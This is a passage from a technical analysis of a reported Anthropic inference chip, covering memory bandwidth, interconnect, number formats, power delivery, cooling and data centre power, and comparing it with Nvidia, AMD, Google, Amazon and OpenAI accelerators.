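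Yuan and Long cite a measurement of 620 tokens per second for DeepSeek-R1 on eight H100s, or about 0.6% of the chips' peak 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek's own system, which spreads the model's experts over 144 GPUs and serves thousands of users, reaches 20–25%. Yuan and Long use these figures to promote a competing kind of accelerator, with cheap memory and little arithmetic, so their cost comparisons need some caution, but the 0.6% is easy to check from the throughput. An operator as large as Anthropic would have enough users to run the bigger, more efficient kind of system.

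### Why the links between chips matter

A single chip could not hold the largest models. *A3C3* (2026) puts current large language models at hundreds of billions to several trillion weights. One trillion INT8 weights take up 1,000 GB, so they would need at least six chips with 192 GB each or four with 288 GB each, not counting space for the cache. Operators also spread smaller models over several chips because the combined bandwidth reduces the time needed to generate each token.

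Engineers commonly divide a model among chips in two ways. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next chip. This needs little communication, but each token still has to go through every layer in turn, so a single user doesn't get answers any faster. In tensor parallelism, the chips split each layer and work on it at the same time. Each chip reads only its share of the layer's weights, but the chips have to combine their results several times per layer before they can continue.

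Davies and colleagues assume three such exchanges per layer and test delays from 0.2 to 10 microseconds for each. Applying the same range to the 100 GB model with 80 layers shows how much the delay matters. Eight chips would read the weights in about 1.6 ms instead of 12.5 ms, and would exchange results 240 times per token. Ignoring the cache, a single user would get:

- about 620 tokens per second with a delay of 0.2 microseconds per exchange;
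- about 520 with 1.5 microseconds;
- about 250 with 10 microseconds.

With the slowest links, the chips would spend more time waiting for one another than reading memory. This waiting time tends to grow with the number of chips. In Davies and colleagues' model, going from 8 to 128 chips raises the speed of Llama 3 405B for one user from 86 to 776 tokens per second, so 16 times as many chips make it only nine times as fast. These speeds are calculated limits that leave out software overheads.

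Ma and Patterson argue that delay matters more than bandwidth during generation because the messages between chips are often small. In training, bandwidth usually matters more. A company designing a chip only for inference might therefore choose different links from those in a general-purpose accelerator.

No report gives the speed, delay or type of the links in Anthropic's chip. Design & Reuse mentions networking only as part of the custom infrastructure that Anthropic would need. This gap is as serious as the missing bandwidth figure, because two chip designs with the same TOPS and memory could differ by a factor of two or more in how fast groups of them run a large model.

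### What INT8 means for accuracy

INT8 divides its range into evenly spaced steps, and the largest number in a group determines how wide they are. This works well when the numbers are similar in size. If most lie between −1 and 1 but one is 60, the steps must be about 0.47 wide, and every number between −0.23 and 0.23 rounds to zero.

Such outliers are a bigger problem for activations, the intermediate results that pass between layers, than for the weights. A chip needs both in INT8 to use its INT8 circuits fully. Chen mentions SmoothQuant, which divides the activations that tend to be large by a constant and multiplies the matching weights by the same constant. This leaves the product unchanged but makes the activations easier to round.

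FP8 is a floating-point format that also uses one byte. A common version has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the digits. Its steps widen as the numbers get larger, from 0.125 between 1 and 2 to 4 between 32 and 64. It can therefore store the 60 and still distinguish most of the small numbers in the same group. In a group without outliers, INT8 is more precise for all but the smallest numbers, because it doesn't use any bits for an exponent. Both formats use the same amount of memory, so switching between them would not change the time needed to fetch the weights.

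FP4, a 4-bit format, would halve the weights to about 50 GB and raise the ideal speed for one user from 80 to about 160 tokens per second. But a common version of FP4 can represent only eight absolute values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Engineers make this usable by giving each small group of weights, often 16 or 32, its own scale factor, which takes up a little extra memory. The risk of losing accuracy is still much greater than with 8 bits.

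A chip with INT8 circuits could also store weights in 4 bits and expand them just before multiplying. This would save memory and bandwidth but not speed up the arithmetic. The software has to handle the 4-bit weights efficiently. In Chen's tests on the L4, a model that took 62 ms per token with 16-bit weights took 59, 45 or 17 ms with three different 4-bit methods, although all three should have cut the weight data to about a quarter.

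The reports do not show that INT8 is the only format the chip would support. Accelerators usually support several, and a journalist or supplier may have quoted INT8 because TOPS figures are usually given in that format. No known public test measures how much accuracy Claude would lose when run in INT8. Anthropic could reduce the loss by simulating INT8 rounding during training, so that the model learns weights that tolerate it.

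### Does the 4,000 TOPS figure count sparsity?

Some chips can skip part of the arithmetic if two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This is called structured sparsity, and manufacturers often advertise the doubled rate it allows. Yuan and Long halve such figures in their comparisons because, they write, the language models in use do not rely on structured sparsity. The rate without it is called the dense rate.

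Neither Design & Reuse nor HardverFokusz.hu specifies whether the 4,000 TOPS is a dense rate or one that includes sparsity. If it includes sparsity, the dense rate would be 2,000 TOPS. Reading the 10,000-token prompt would then take one second instead of half a second, and the maximum total output for the 100 GB model would fall to 10,000 tokens per second, at a batch of 125. A single user would still get 80 tokens per second, because memory bandwidth sets that limit.

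## What does a 1,300 W chip need in a data centre?

At full load, the reported chip would need about 1,700 amperes at its core voltage and about 1.9 litres of cooling water a minute. The reported first run of 200,000 chips would draw 260 MW. Servers, networking and conversion losses would probably raise that to between 425 and 500 MW, and getting a grid connection that large can take longer than putting up the buildings.

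### What the 1,300 W covers

The TDP covers the chip's sustained heat but not heat from the rest of the server, such as the central processors, network cards, pumps and fans. It also leaves out most of the power lost in the wiring that leads to the chip. Electronic Design's *What's the Difference Between Lateral and Vertical Power Delivery?* puts those losses at more than 20% of TDP in some designs, which would be over 260 W here.

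It is unclear from the October items whether the 1,300 W includes the memory. It probably does, because the HBM would share a package and cooling with the processor. If moving one bit from HBM to the processor takes 4 picojoules, a plausible figure for this type of memory, reading 8 TB/s takes about 260 W, which would leave about 1,040 W of the 1,300 W for the processor. If the 1,300 W covers only the processor, the whole package would draw about 1,560 W, and 200,000 packages would need about 50 MW more.

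### Getting 1,700 amperes into the chip

Electrical power is voltage multiplied by current, so delivering the same power at a lower voltage requires more current. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (Zahner, Habibi and Ferdowsi, 2026) reports that processors now run at about 0.6–0.8 V, down from around 1 V. At 0.75 V, a 1,300 W chip would draw about 1,733 amperes, while the main breaker of a modern American house typically allows 200.

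The true current would be somewhat lower, because memory and data links run at other voltages. Each main power supply has 40 to 50 secondary ones around it, according to Electronic Design. If the memory takes 260 W of the total, the processor would need about 1,400 amperes. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Voltage Regulation Moves Into The Package*, an executive at the power-chip company Empower Semiconductor puts today's range at 1,000 to 1,500 amperes, so the reported chip would be near the top of what engineers already handle.

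No data centre could distribute power at 0.75 V, because the wires would lose too much of it as heat. That loss equals the square of the current multiplied by the wire's resistance, so delivering the same power at half the voltage doubles the current and quadruples the loss. Operators therefore keep the voltage high for as long as possible and lower it in stages. Nvidia's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* describes the usual sequence, which starts with a grid feed of, for example, 35,000 V. The table shows the current needed to deliver one chip's 1,300 W at each stage, ignoring losses.

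| Stage | Voltage | Current for 1,300 W |
|---|---|---|
| Grid feed to the site | 35,000 V AC | 0.02 A |
| Distribution to the racks | 480 V AC | 1.6 A |
| Distribution inside a rack | 54 V DC | 24 A |
| Intermediate supply on the board | 12 V DC | 108 A |
| Processor core | 0.75 V DC | 1,733 A |

The last conversion multiplies the current by 16, so the distance between the final converter, called a voltage regulator, and the processor matters. In most servers the regulators sit beside the processor, and the current travels sideways through the circuit board. Vicor, which sells power modules, tested a board that could supply 1,000 amperes. Moving one of the board's three modules underneath the processor's position reduced the resistance of the path from 60 to 11 millionths of an ohm. At 1,733 amperes, that would cut the loss from about 180 W to 33 W. Vicor used a dummy load instead of a processor.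 A real processor also needs space on the board for its data connections, so a working design might gain less.

The regulators also have to cope with sudden changes. Zahner and colleagues write that a processor going from idle to full load can increase its current by 2,000 amperes or more per microsecond, while its voltage should stay within 5–10% of the intended value. They give a simple formula for how much the power supply may resist such a change:

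highest acceptable impedance = allowed voltage drop ÷ largest jump in current

Impedance is resistance that also accounts for how a circuit responds to changing currents. If the reported chip jumped from 30% to 100% of its full current, the step would be about 1,200 amperes. Keeping the resulting voltage drop within 5% of 0.75 V, or 0.0375 V, would require an impedance of at most 31 millionths of an ohm. A regulator can't respond quickly enough to supply such a jump, so designers place capacitors, which store small amounts of charge, at several points along the path. Those closest to the transistors respond first but store the least, and larger, slower ones then supply current until the regulator can.

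In simulations by Zahner and colleagues, placing the regulator directly below the die instead of 50 mm away nearly halved the inductance of the current loop. Lower inductance lets the current change faster. But a regulator there has to be thin enough to fit under the board, and its heat is harder to remove. Anthropic's board designers would have to choose the regulator's position early, because it affects the package, the board and the cooling.

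### Higher voltages in the rack

A rack of accelerators has the same problem on a larger scale. Nvidia's VR200 rack draws about 225 kW, up from about 150 kW for the previous GB300, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA's 800V Power Rack to Debut as an Optional Configuration* (2026). Delivering 225 kW takes nearly 4,200 amperes at 54 V, which calls for thick copper bars, but only about 280 amperes at 800 V. Flex, which makes power equipment, calculates in *Megawatt racks are coming* (2026) that going from 48 V to 800 V cuts the current by a factor of 17 and the power lost in the same conductors by a factor of 289.

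Nvidia, Google and Microsoft are developing a common 800 V DC system, but in 2026 most AI data centres still use alternating current up to the rack. *800 VDC Architecture*, an Nvidia white paper by Huntington and Tu, describes AC as the default and 800 V as an addition. The first product, which was due to enter production in the third quarter of 2026, is a separate power rack that takes in ordinary AC and sends 800 V to the compute racks next to it. Each compute rack then converts the 800 V down to 54 V, so the current inside it stays as high as before.

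The larger savings come when a site converts its power to 800 V once, near the grid connection, and the racks use that voltage directly. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800-VDC Power Architecture From Concept to Production* gives a target of 2027 for units that supply a whole row of racks and 2029 for equipment that converts the grid feed straight to 800 V. TrendForce expects 800 V power racks to be widespread in 2028. The research firm SemiAnalysis is less optimistic and says large-scale use of racks that run directly on 800 V could slip beyond 2028 (Monica Chen, 2026, *Nvidia 800V HVDC enters production in 1Q27, Delta set for 2Q ramp*). A few sites already run on 800 V, including Foxconn's 40 MW data centre in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, according to NAND Research.

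Anthropic's chip would not necessarily need 800 V power distribution. The GB300 rack holds 72 GPUs, so its 150 kW comes to about 2,080 W per GPU. Nvidia rates each GPU at up to 1,400 W, which leaves nearly 700 W per GPU for central processors, networking and losses inside the rack. With the same overhead, the reported chip would need about 2,000 W. A rack of 64 would then draw 128 kW, within the 145 kW that Huntington and Tu give for Nvidia's first generation of rack power equipment. The second generation, which also distributes 54 V, can supply 330 kW, enough for about 165 chips. The case for 800 V would be stronger if Anthropic wanted to pack several hundred chips close together to shorten the links between them.

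### Removing the heat

In direct liquid cooling, a metal block with fine channels, called a cold plate, presses against the top of the chip, and a pump pushes water through it. One equation gives the flow:

heat removed per second = mass of water per second × specific heat × temperature rise

Warming one kilogram of water by one degree Celsius takes about 4,186 joules. If the water enters at 40 °C and leaves at 50 °C, removing 1,300 W of heat takes 1,300 ÷ (4,186 × 10) = 0.031 kg of water per second, or about 1.9 litres a minute. A smaller temperature rise would need more water. A rack of 64 chips would need about 120 litres a minute for the chips alone.

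Air can carry away the same heat, but a litre of air absorbs only about 1/3,500 as much as a litre of water for the same temperature rise. If the air warms by 20 °C, a rack of 64 chips would need about 3.5 cubic metres of it every second. That air would move at nearly 3 metres per second through an opening 0.6 m wide and 2 m high, and much faster through the narrow gaps between components. The fans would be loud and use a noticeable share of the rack's power.

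Air cooling has no fixed wattage limit. Engineers can cool a 1,300 W chip with air if they give it enough space, because a taller heat sink has more surface to warm the air. But that spreads the chips over more racks and lengthens the connections between them, which slows down a model that runs on several chips. Nvidia has chosen liquid cooling for its densest systems, and SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia unveils its vision for gigawatt 'AI factories'* (2025) describes the Vera Rubin rack as entirely liquid-cooled. Huntington and Tu expect the power supplies to be liquid-cooled too in the generation that supplies up to 570 kW per rack. Anthropic's chip would almost certainly use liquid cooling if its racks were anywhere near as dense as Nvidia's.

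The warm water flows from the racks to a coolant distribution unit, which transfers the heat to a second loop that serves the building and then pumps the water back. Delta, a Taiwanese supplier, has introduced a unit that can handle 2.4 MW of heat, according to BriefGlance's *Delta Unveils 800 VDC Power and Cooling Solutions for NVIDIA AI Factories*. The first run of chips would need about 110 of these units.

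The water in these loops circulates, so the 1.9 litres a minute is not consumed. A site does consume water if it cools the outer loop by evaporation. Removing all 260 MW of heat this way would take roughly 9 million litres a day. Dry coolers, which work like large car radiators, avoid this but need more space and more fan power in hot weather. Water has become a political issue for data centres. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Detroit City Council resolution against their unrestricted water use and a nearby utility authority that suspended one site's supply for a year.

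### Power for 200,000 chips

At 1,300 W each, 200,000 chips would draw 260 MW. Complete racks would draw 400 MW at 2,000 W per chip, the estimate based on Nvidia's GB300 rack. Anthropic might need less power, because an inference server may need fewer central processors than Nvidia's rack has. Every 100 W saved per chip would reduce the total by 20 MW.

More power is lost between the grid and the racks. Nexithon Technologies' *79.8% to 93.8%* (2026) reports a model by the energy research company Enverus, in which 79.8% of the electricity entering a conventional AI data centre reaches the processors, compared with 93.8% in one built for 800 V. Dividing the racks' 400 MW by these efficiencies gives a site demand of about 500 MW or 425 MW. This calculation counts some losses twice, because the 400 MW already includes conversion losses inside the racks, but it leaves out the building's cooling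 equipment. The first error makes the estimates too high and the second makes them too low, and either could be larger.

A site of that size would equal a fifth to a quarter of the two gigawatts of GPUs that AMD agreed to supply to Anthropic, as James reported. Anthropic would not need all that capacity at once or in one place, because chips from a production run arrive over months and it could divide them among several sites.

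A data centre usually takes less time to build than to connect to the grid. Song and colleagues write that construction takes 18 to 36 months, while the grid operator's work takes 5 to 10 years. They put the time from planning to connection at 2.5 years in Dallas, five in Atlanta and seven in Virginia. According to TrendForce, large transformers took about two and a half years to arrive as of mid-2025, and those for the highest-voltage lines took four to five. Anthropic would therefore have to look for power before the chips were finished. If it wanted the chip in service by 2028, it would probably have to use sites that already have a connection or are well advanced in the queue.

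Construction in those three American markets costs $10–12 million per megawatt, according to Song and colleagues. At that rate, building for 400 MW of racks would cost $4–4.8 billion, which is too low to include the accelerators.

### Energy per chip and per token

A chip running at 1,300 W all year uses about 11,400 kWh. At an assumed price of 8 US cents per kWh, that electricity would cost about $910 a year, and each additional cent per kWh would add $114. Including the chip's share of the electricity used by the rest of the server and site, the cost would be $1,500 to $1,750. All 200,000 chips would use 2.3 TWh a year before overheads, about half a percent of the 416 TWh that Song and colleagues estimate the world's data centres consumed in 2024.

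A 1,300 W chip would use 0.065 joules per token at the ideal rate of 20,000 tokens per second for a model with 100 GB of weights, which assumes almost no key-value cache. A 192 GB chip full of 8,000-token conversations would generate roughly 2,900 tokens per second and use 0.45 joules per token. A chip serving a single user at 80 tokens per second would use 16 joules per token. The last two figures are probably somewhat too high, because a chip waiting for data from memory leaves most of its arithmetic units idle and draws less than its full rated power.

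Demand also varies over the day, and an idle accelerator still uses power. Nvidia says an idle rack draws around 30% of its maximum power. If a chip worked half the time and idled at 30% for the rest, the energy per token would rise by 30%. Adding the servers and the site's losses brings the 0.45 joules to about 1 joule, about 15 times the ideal figure. At 8 cents per kWh, the electricity for a million tokens would cost about 2 cents. This estimate leaves out the energy for reading prompts, and a model spread over many chips would need more.

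Idling creates a second problem in training, because thousands of accelerators work and pause in unison. Nvidia describes racks that swing between 30% and 100% of full power within milliseconds, which can disturb the grid. To smooth these swings, each power supply in its new power racks stores 1,200 joules, enough for about 65 milliseconds at full output. A chip used only to answer requests would cause less trouble, since requests start and finish at different times.

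### Boards, racks and networks for a new chip

A customer who buys Nvidia's accelerators can also buy the equipment needed to run them. Nvidia counted more than 50 partners preparing for its Vera Rubin racks, and more than 80 companies are building equipment for its 800 V system, according to Nvidia's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture*. Anthropic's chip would start without such suppliers. Someone would have to design a circuit board with the right regulators and dozens of smaller power supplies, a cold plate that fits the package, and the cables and switches that link the chips. All of it would then need testing together, because a leaking connector or an unstable power supply can put a rack out of service even if every chip works.

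TechPowerUp's paragraph on Design & Reuse gives the need for custom networking, racks, power and cooling as a reason for Anthropic to start with a small run. That design work costs about the same for a thousand racks as for ten thousand, so a company would want to know the system works before ordering millions of chips.

The power figures, however, make a run of 200,000 chips look more like a first full deployment than a trial, though it would be small compared with the volumes of established accelerators. At 64 chips per rack, they would fill more than 3,000 racks and need a site of over 400 MW. A few dozen racks would expose most faults in the boards and cooling, and a few hundred would test the network at a realistic scale. Anthropic could still stop after the run, but by then it would have committed billions of dollars to buildings and power.

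Anthropic could reduce that risk by using standard equipment wherever possible. Much of the 800 V hardware follows open specifications, so it is not tied to Nvidia's chips. ServerNews' *Vertiv дополнила серию решений для электропитания 800 В DC* (2026) describes a Vertiv power rack with 30 modules of 30 kW each, enough for about 450 of the reported chips with their servers. Cooling units and transformers also work with any company's processors. Anthropic would still need its own board, cold plate and links between chips, unless it designed the chip to fit a supplier's existing system.

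## How does it compare with other AI chips?

The reported chip's specifications look closer to those of accelerators from 2024 and 2025 than to those arriving in 2026 and 2027. Its peak efficiency would be about 3.1 TOPS per watt, slightly below that of Nvidia's GB300 and probably about a third that of OpenAI's Jalapeño. That alone would not make it a bad investment, since Amazon's Trainium3 does more inference work per dollar than the GB300 despite having lower peak figures.

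### Published specifications

The table compares the reported chip with those of Anthropic's four current suppliers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) and with Jalapeño. The compute column gives 8-bit compute rates without sparsity, in TOPS. The reported chip's rate is for INT8, and the others are for FP8.

| Chip | 8-bit compute | Memory | Bandwidth | Power rating | Process | First availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
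| Reported chip | about 4,000, sparsity unclear | 192 or 288 GB HBM3E | not reported | 1,300 W | Samsung 2 nm | not reported |
| Nvidia B200 (in GB200) | 5,000 | 192 GB HBM3E | 8 TB/s | 1,200 W | TSMC 4NP | late 2024 |
| Nvidia B300 (in GB300) | 5,000 | 288 GB HBM3E | 8 TB/s | 1,400 W | TSMC 4NP | 2025 |
| AMD MI355X | 5,000 or 10,000 | 288 GB HBM3E | 8 TB/s | 1,400 W | TSMC 3 nm | 2025 |
| Google Ironwood | 4,614 | 192 GB HBM3E | 7.4 TB/s | unpublished | 3 nm | November 2025 |
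| Amazon Trainium3 | 2,520 | 144 GB HBM3E | 4.9 TB/s | unpublished | 3 nm | December 2025 |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 17,500 | 288 GB HBM4 | up to 22 TB/s | 1,800–2,300 W | TSMC 3 nm | mid-2026 |
| AMD MI450 | 20,000, sparsity unclear | 432 GB HBM4 | 19.6 TB/s | unpublished | TSMC 2 nm | planned for late 2026 |
| Google TPU 8i | 5,000 or 10,100 | 288 GB HBM3E | 8.6 TB/s | unpublished | TSMC, 2 or 3 nm | "coming soon" in November 2026 |
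| OpenAI Jalapeño | unpublished (13,400 at 4 bits) | 216 GB HBM4 | 15.4 TB/s | 700 W | TSMC 3 nm | planned for end of 2026 |
| Amazon Trainium4 | up to 25,000 | 288 GB | 24.5 TB/s | unpublished | unpublished | planned for late 2027 |

The Ironwood figures come mainly from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, and the Trainium3 figures mainly from AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025). For Nvidia's two Blackwell chips, Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator competing directly against Blackwell Ultra* gives 360,000 TOPS for a rack of 72, or 5,000 per chip. The power ratings for both chips are those OpenAI used in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026).

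Some of the 8-bit rates are less certain than they look. Wccftech's *Nvidia Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* gives Rubin 50,000 TOPS, but at 4 bits. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, puts the dense 4-bit rate at 17,500 for each of Rubin's two dies, or 35,000 in total. The table's 8-bit rate for Rubin is an estimate, half of that total, because Nvidia's B200 runs 8-bit numbers at half its 4-bit rate.

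AMD's rates may also include sparsity. Wccftech's *AMD’s Instinct MI450 Reportedly Secures A Major AI Customer* gives 20,000 for the new generation, double the previous generation's rate, which implies 10,000 for the MI355X. If the 10,000 includes sparsity, the MI355X's dense rate is 5,000.

In *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) list only a 4-bit rate, 10,100, for TPU 8i. They write that 4-bit arithmetic doubles the throughput of its sister chip, TPU 8t, so the 8i's 8-bit rate may be about 5,000. But heise's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* gives an 8-bit (FP8) total for a 1,152-chip pod that works out to 10,100 per chip. Either the 8i runs both formats at the same speed or someone mislabelled a number.

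The figures in the Trainium4 row are Trainium3's multiplied by Amazon's targets. EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026) lists those targets as ten times the computing performance, five times the bandwidth and twice the memory. The tenfold gain may apply only to 4-bit arithmetic.

### Operations per watt

Dividing peak compute by the power rating gives peak efficiency. For the reported chip, 4,000 ÷ 1,300 is about 3.1 TOPS per watt.

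| Chip | 8-bit TOPS ÷ watts | TOPS per watt |
|---|---|---|
| Reported chip (INT8) | 4,000 ÷ 1,300 | 3.1 |
| Nvidia B300 | 5,000 ÷ 1,400 | 3.6 |
| AMD MI355X, lower figure | 5,000 ÷ 1,400 | 3.6 |
| Nvidia B200 | 5,000 ÷ 1,200 | 4.2 |
| Google Ironwood, estimated power | 4,614 ÷ 1,000 | 4.6 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 5,000 ÷ 750 | 6.7 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17,500 ÷ 1,800–2,300 | 7.6–9.7 |
| OpenAI Jalapeño, half its 4-bit rate | 6,700 ÷ 700 | 9.6 |

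XPU.pub estimated Ironwood's power by dividing Google's figure of nearly 10 MW for a pod by the pod's 9,216 chips. If the 10 MW includes other equipment, each chip draws less power and is more efficient than the table shows. The figures for Maia 200, Microsoft's inference chip, are weaker evidence than the rest because they come from *Silicon Signal*, a personal web page.

The reported chip does the fewest operations per watt, which is odd for a 2 nm design. B200 uses a much older process and would still do about a third more. The number format makes the result stranger, since INT8 circuits are usually smaller than FP8 circuits and use less energy. If the 4,000 TOPS figure includes sparsity, the dense efficiency would be only 1.5 TOPS per watt.

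The low efficiency may have an innocent explanation. The 1,300 W may be a limit for cooling design, well above what the chip would normally draw. OpenAI rates Jalapeño at 700 W but measured no more than 550 W of sustained power in its tests. Anthropic may also have chosen to use chip area for memory inside the processor instead of arithmetic units. But the low efficiency is also a reason to doubt the report. Someone who invented a specification by adjusting Nvidia's Blackwell figures would produce something very similar, since the two memory options match B200 and B300 exactly and the power rating is halfway between theirs.

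Chipmakers also rarely advertise INT8 performance for new chips. Tom's Hardware's comparison, in the fuller copy on 3dtested, lists the same rate for INT8 and FP8 on B200, but only 330 TOPS for INT8 on B300. Nvidia cut INT8 performance by a factor of 15 within one generation and raised 4-bit performance by half. Google and OpenAI highlight 4-bit rates for their newest chips. None of the reports mentions a 4-bit mode for the reported chip. If it had one that ran at twice the INT8 rate, it would reach 8,000 TOPS, still well short of Jalapeño's 13,400.

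### HBM3E or HBM4

An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data lines, twice as many as HBM3E. At 10 gigabits per second per line, one stack provides 2,048 × 10 ÷ 8 = 2,560 GB/s, compared with 1,254 GB/s for the fastest HBM3E. Jalapeño therefore needs only six stacks to reach 15.4 TB/s. In the earlier example of a model with 100 GB of weights, memory bandwidth would limit a single user to about 154 tokens per second on Jalapeño and about 80 on the reported chip, assuming it has 8 TB/s.

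Bandwidth per watt shows the gap more clearly. At 8 TB/s, the reported chip would read about 6 GB/s per watt of rated power. B200 reads about 7, B300 about 6, Rubin 10 to 12, and Jalapeño 22.

But HBM3E would not make the chip unusual. Google's TPU 8i, an inference chip announced in April 2026, uses HBM3E and has the same 288 GB as the larger reported option. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed it as "coming soon" in mid-November. Google has more experience with custom AI chips than any rival, so its choice suggests HBM3E is still a sensible memory for a chip entering service in late 2026.

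Anthropic's chip would probably come later than that. OpenAI sent Jalapeño to the foundry in November 2025 and plans to start using it at the end of 2026, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the output in late 2027. If Anthropic's design reached the foundry in early 2027 and took as long, the first chips would go into service in 2028. By then, Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and probably Amazon would all have been using HBM4 or newer memory for months or years.

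Samsung can make newer memory than HBM3E. Shan and colleagues think it probably supplies the HBM4 for Jalapeño, and HardverFokusz.hu reported in a 7 October headline that Nvidia had qualified Samsung's HBM4E, the next generation. Anthropic would therefore be choosing HBM3E for its cost or availability. More HBM3E may become available to other customers as Nvidia and AMD move to HBM4. Anthropic would have to choose early, because the processor's memory interface has to match the number of data lines in the stacks.

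### Would it be out of date on arrival?

The reported chip would be ordinary among those with HBM3E, but its specification is arguably dated next to newer chips. It would have about a fifth to a quarter of the 8-bit compute of Rubin or the MI450 and roughly 40% of the bandwidth, though Rubin also uses much more power. Competing chips are also improving. According to 凤凰网's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), Amazon has raised its targets for Trainium4 from six times the compute and four times the bandwidth of Trainium3 a year earlier to ten times and five times. Google has announced a TPU 8i Max with double the compute and bandwidth of the 8i.

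Low efficiency matters more when electricity is scarce. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* calls power "a binding constraint" in today's data centres, and Shan and colleagues say that OpenAI designed Jalapeño around performance per watt because it is short of power, not money. A deployment of 200,000 of the reported chips would draw 260 MW. The same power could run about 370,000 Jalapeños, which together would have 3.6 times the memory bandwidth. Anthropic cannot buy Jalapeños, but the comparison shows what a design with the same power budget can achieve.

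Liu took the other view in DIGITIMES, that cheap inference matters more to Anthropic than top speed. Liu was writing three months before the October figures, and so was judging the project's purpose, not defending this specification.

Trainium3 is the best evidence for this view. It has half the FP8 compute of B300, half the memory and about 60% of the bandwidth. Yet *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that it beats GB300 on performance per dollar in InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark for serving language models. Anthropic knows this chip well. Amazon lists Anthropic among the customers cutting training and inference costs by up to 50% with Trainium, although that is a seller's claim and the 50% may not apply to Anthropic.

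ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Google told the conference that inference needs more high-bandwidth memory for each unit of compute. Google's new inference chip, TPU 8i, has 20% less peak 4-bit compute than its new training chip, TPU 8t, but about 30% more memory bandwidth. Anthropic's reported chip would have this kind of balance. At 8 TB/s, it could perform 500 operations for each byte it can read, compared with 625 for both B200 and Ironwood.

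A lower cost can make up for higher power use in general, but that isn't enough to make these figures competitive. Trainium3 was available in 2025, and by 2028 Anthropic's chip would have to compete with Trainium4 and the eighth-generation TPUs, whose makers are also aiming for cheap inference. It would need to be much cheaper than those chips to make up for using more power per answer, and whether it could be depends on its price and development cost. A low price would help less if power is harder for Anthropic to get than money.

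### What peak figures leave out

A group of 128 of OpenAI's Jalapeño chips has almost 2 petabytes per second of memory bandwidth. According to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), OpenAI calculated a ceiling of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second for one user from the bandwidth alone, and acknowledged that the real system falls well below it. Delays within and between chips leave the arithmetic units waiting for data.

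Compute per watt can also understate the gain in inference work. Rubin's dense 4-bit compute per watt is about twice that of B200, but Shan and colleagues report that a Rubin rack delivered 5.4 times as much inference work per megawatt as a GB200 rack. Part of the difference comes from faster memory. They compared Rubin with GB200 results from 2025, when Nvidia's software for GB200 was at a similarly early stage.

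**Interconnect.** The October reports don't describe the links between Anthropic's chips. OpenAI and Google both designed theirs for inference. OpenAI's Jalapeño has 600 GB/s of bandwidth to the other 127 chips in its rack and another 200 GB/s for a larger group of 2,048. Google rearranged the links in TPU 8i so that a message between any two of 1,024 chips needs at most seven hops instead of 16. Gupta and Mugazambi say this reduces delays by up to half in work that needs a lot of communication between chips.

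**Software.** New chips often get much faster after they are made, as their software improves. Shan and colleagues describe how OpenAI's engineers improved Jalapeño's software and more than doubled its throughput at some speeds per user in less than two weeks. An early benchmark of Anthropic's chip could therefore understate its eventual throughput by a factor of two.

Jalapeño processes more tokens per second than GB300 per kilowatt, but fewer per package. On the DeepSeek R1 model, OpenAI measured 19,641 tokens per second per kilowatt for Jalapeño and 11,781 for GB300, counting prompt and answer tokens together. Multiplying by the power ratings gives about 13,700 tokens per second for each Jalapeño and 16,500 for each GB300 package. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* puts Nvidia's lead per package at 20–25%.

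Performance per watt depends on which power draw is counted. OpenAI used the power rating of the chip package, which leaves out the rest of the rack. Shan and colleagues estimate that 128 Jalapeños and their host computers draw about 160 kW, or 1,250 W per chip. A GB300 rack draws about 2,080 W per GPU. With those figures, Jalapeño's per-watt lead on DeepSeek R1 shrinks from about 1.7 times to about 1.4 times.

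### What a fair comparison would measure

Two measurements would tell Anthropic more than any figure in the October reports:

tokens per joule = tokens per second ÷ watts drawn

cost per million tokens = total cost per hour ÷ millions of tokens per hour

Both need the same conditions for every chip. The testers would run one model, with prompts and answers of the same length, and require the same speed for each user, since any chip looks more efficient when users accept slower answers. They would measure power for the whole installation and include the servers, network and building in the cost. They would also check the answers, because a chip can gain speed by rounding numbers more coarsely. Shan and colleagues checked Jalapeño's answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found that it scored about as well as Nvidia's chips.

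Comparisons also need to account for speculative decoding, which OpenAI didn't use when it ran Jalapeño. When OpenAI compared those results with GB300 results that used speculative decoding, Jalapeño's lead per kilowatt on DeepSeek R1 fell from about 1.7 times to 1.5 times.

InferenceX meets many of these conditions, but the Jalapeño tests used single requests with about 8,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 of answer. A coding agent returns to the same long conversation dozens of times, so its speed depends on how well the system stores and reuses the key-value cache. SemiAnalysis has a second benchmark, AgentX, for this kind of work, but Shan and colleagues had seen no Jalapeño results from it by late August. AgentX would be the more useful test for Anthropic, because the company sells so much coding help. Outsiders would have to run it with an open model such as DeepSeek R1, because they cannot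 install Claude on their own hardware.

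## What would Broadcom do, and what would Anthropic do?

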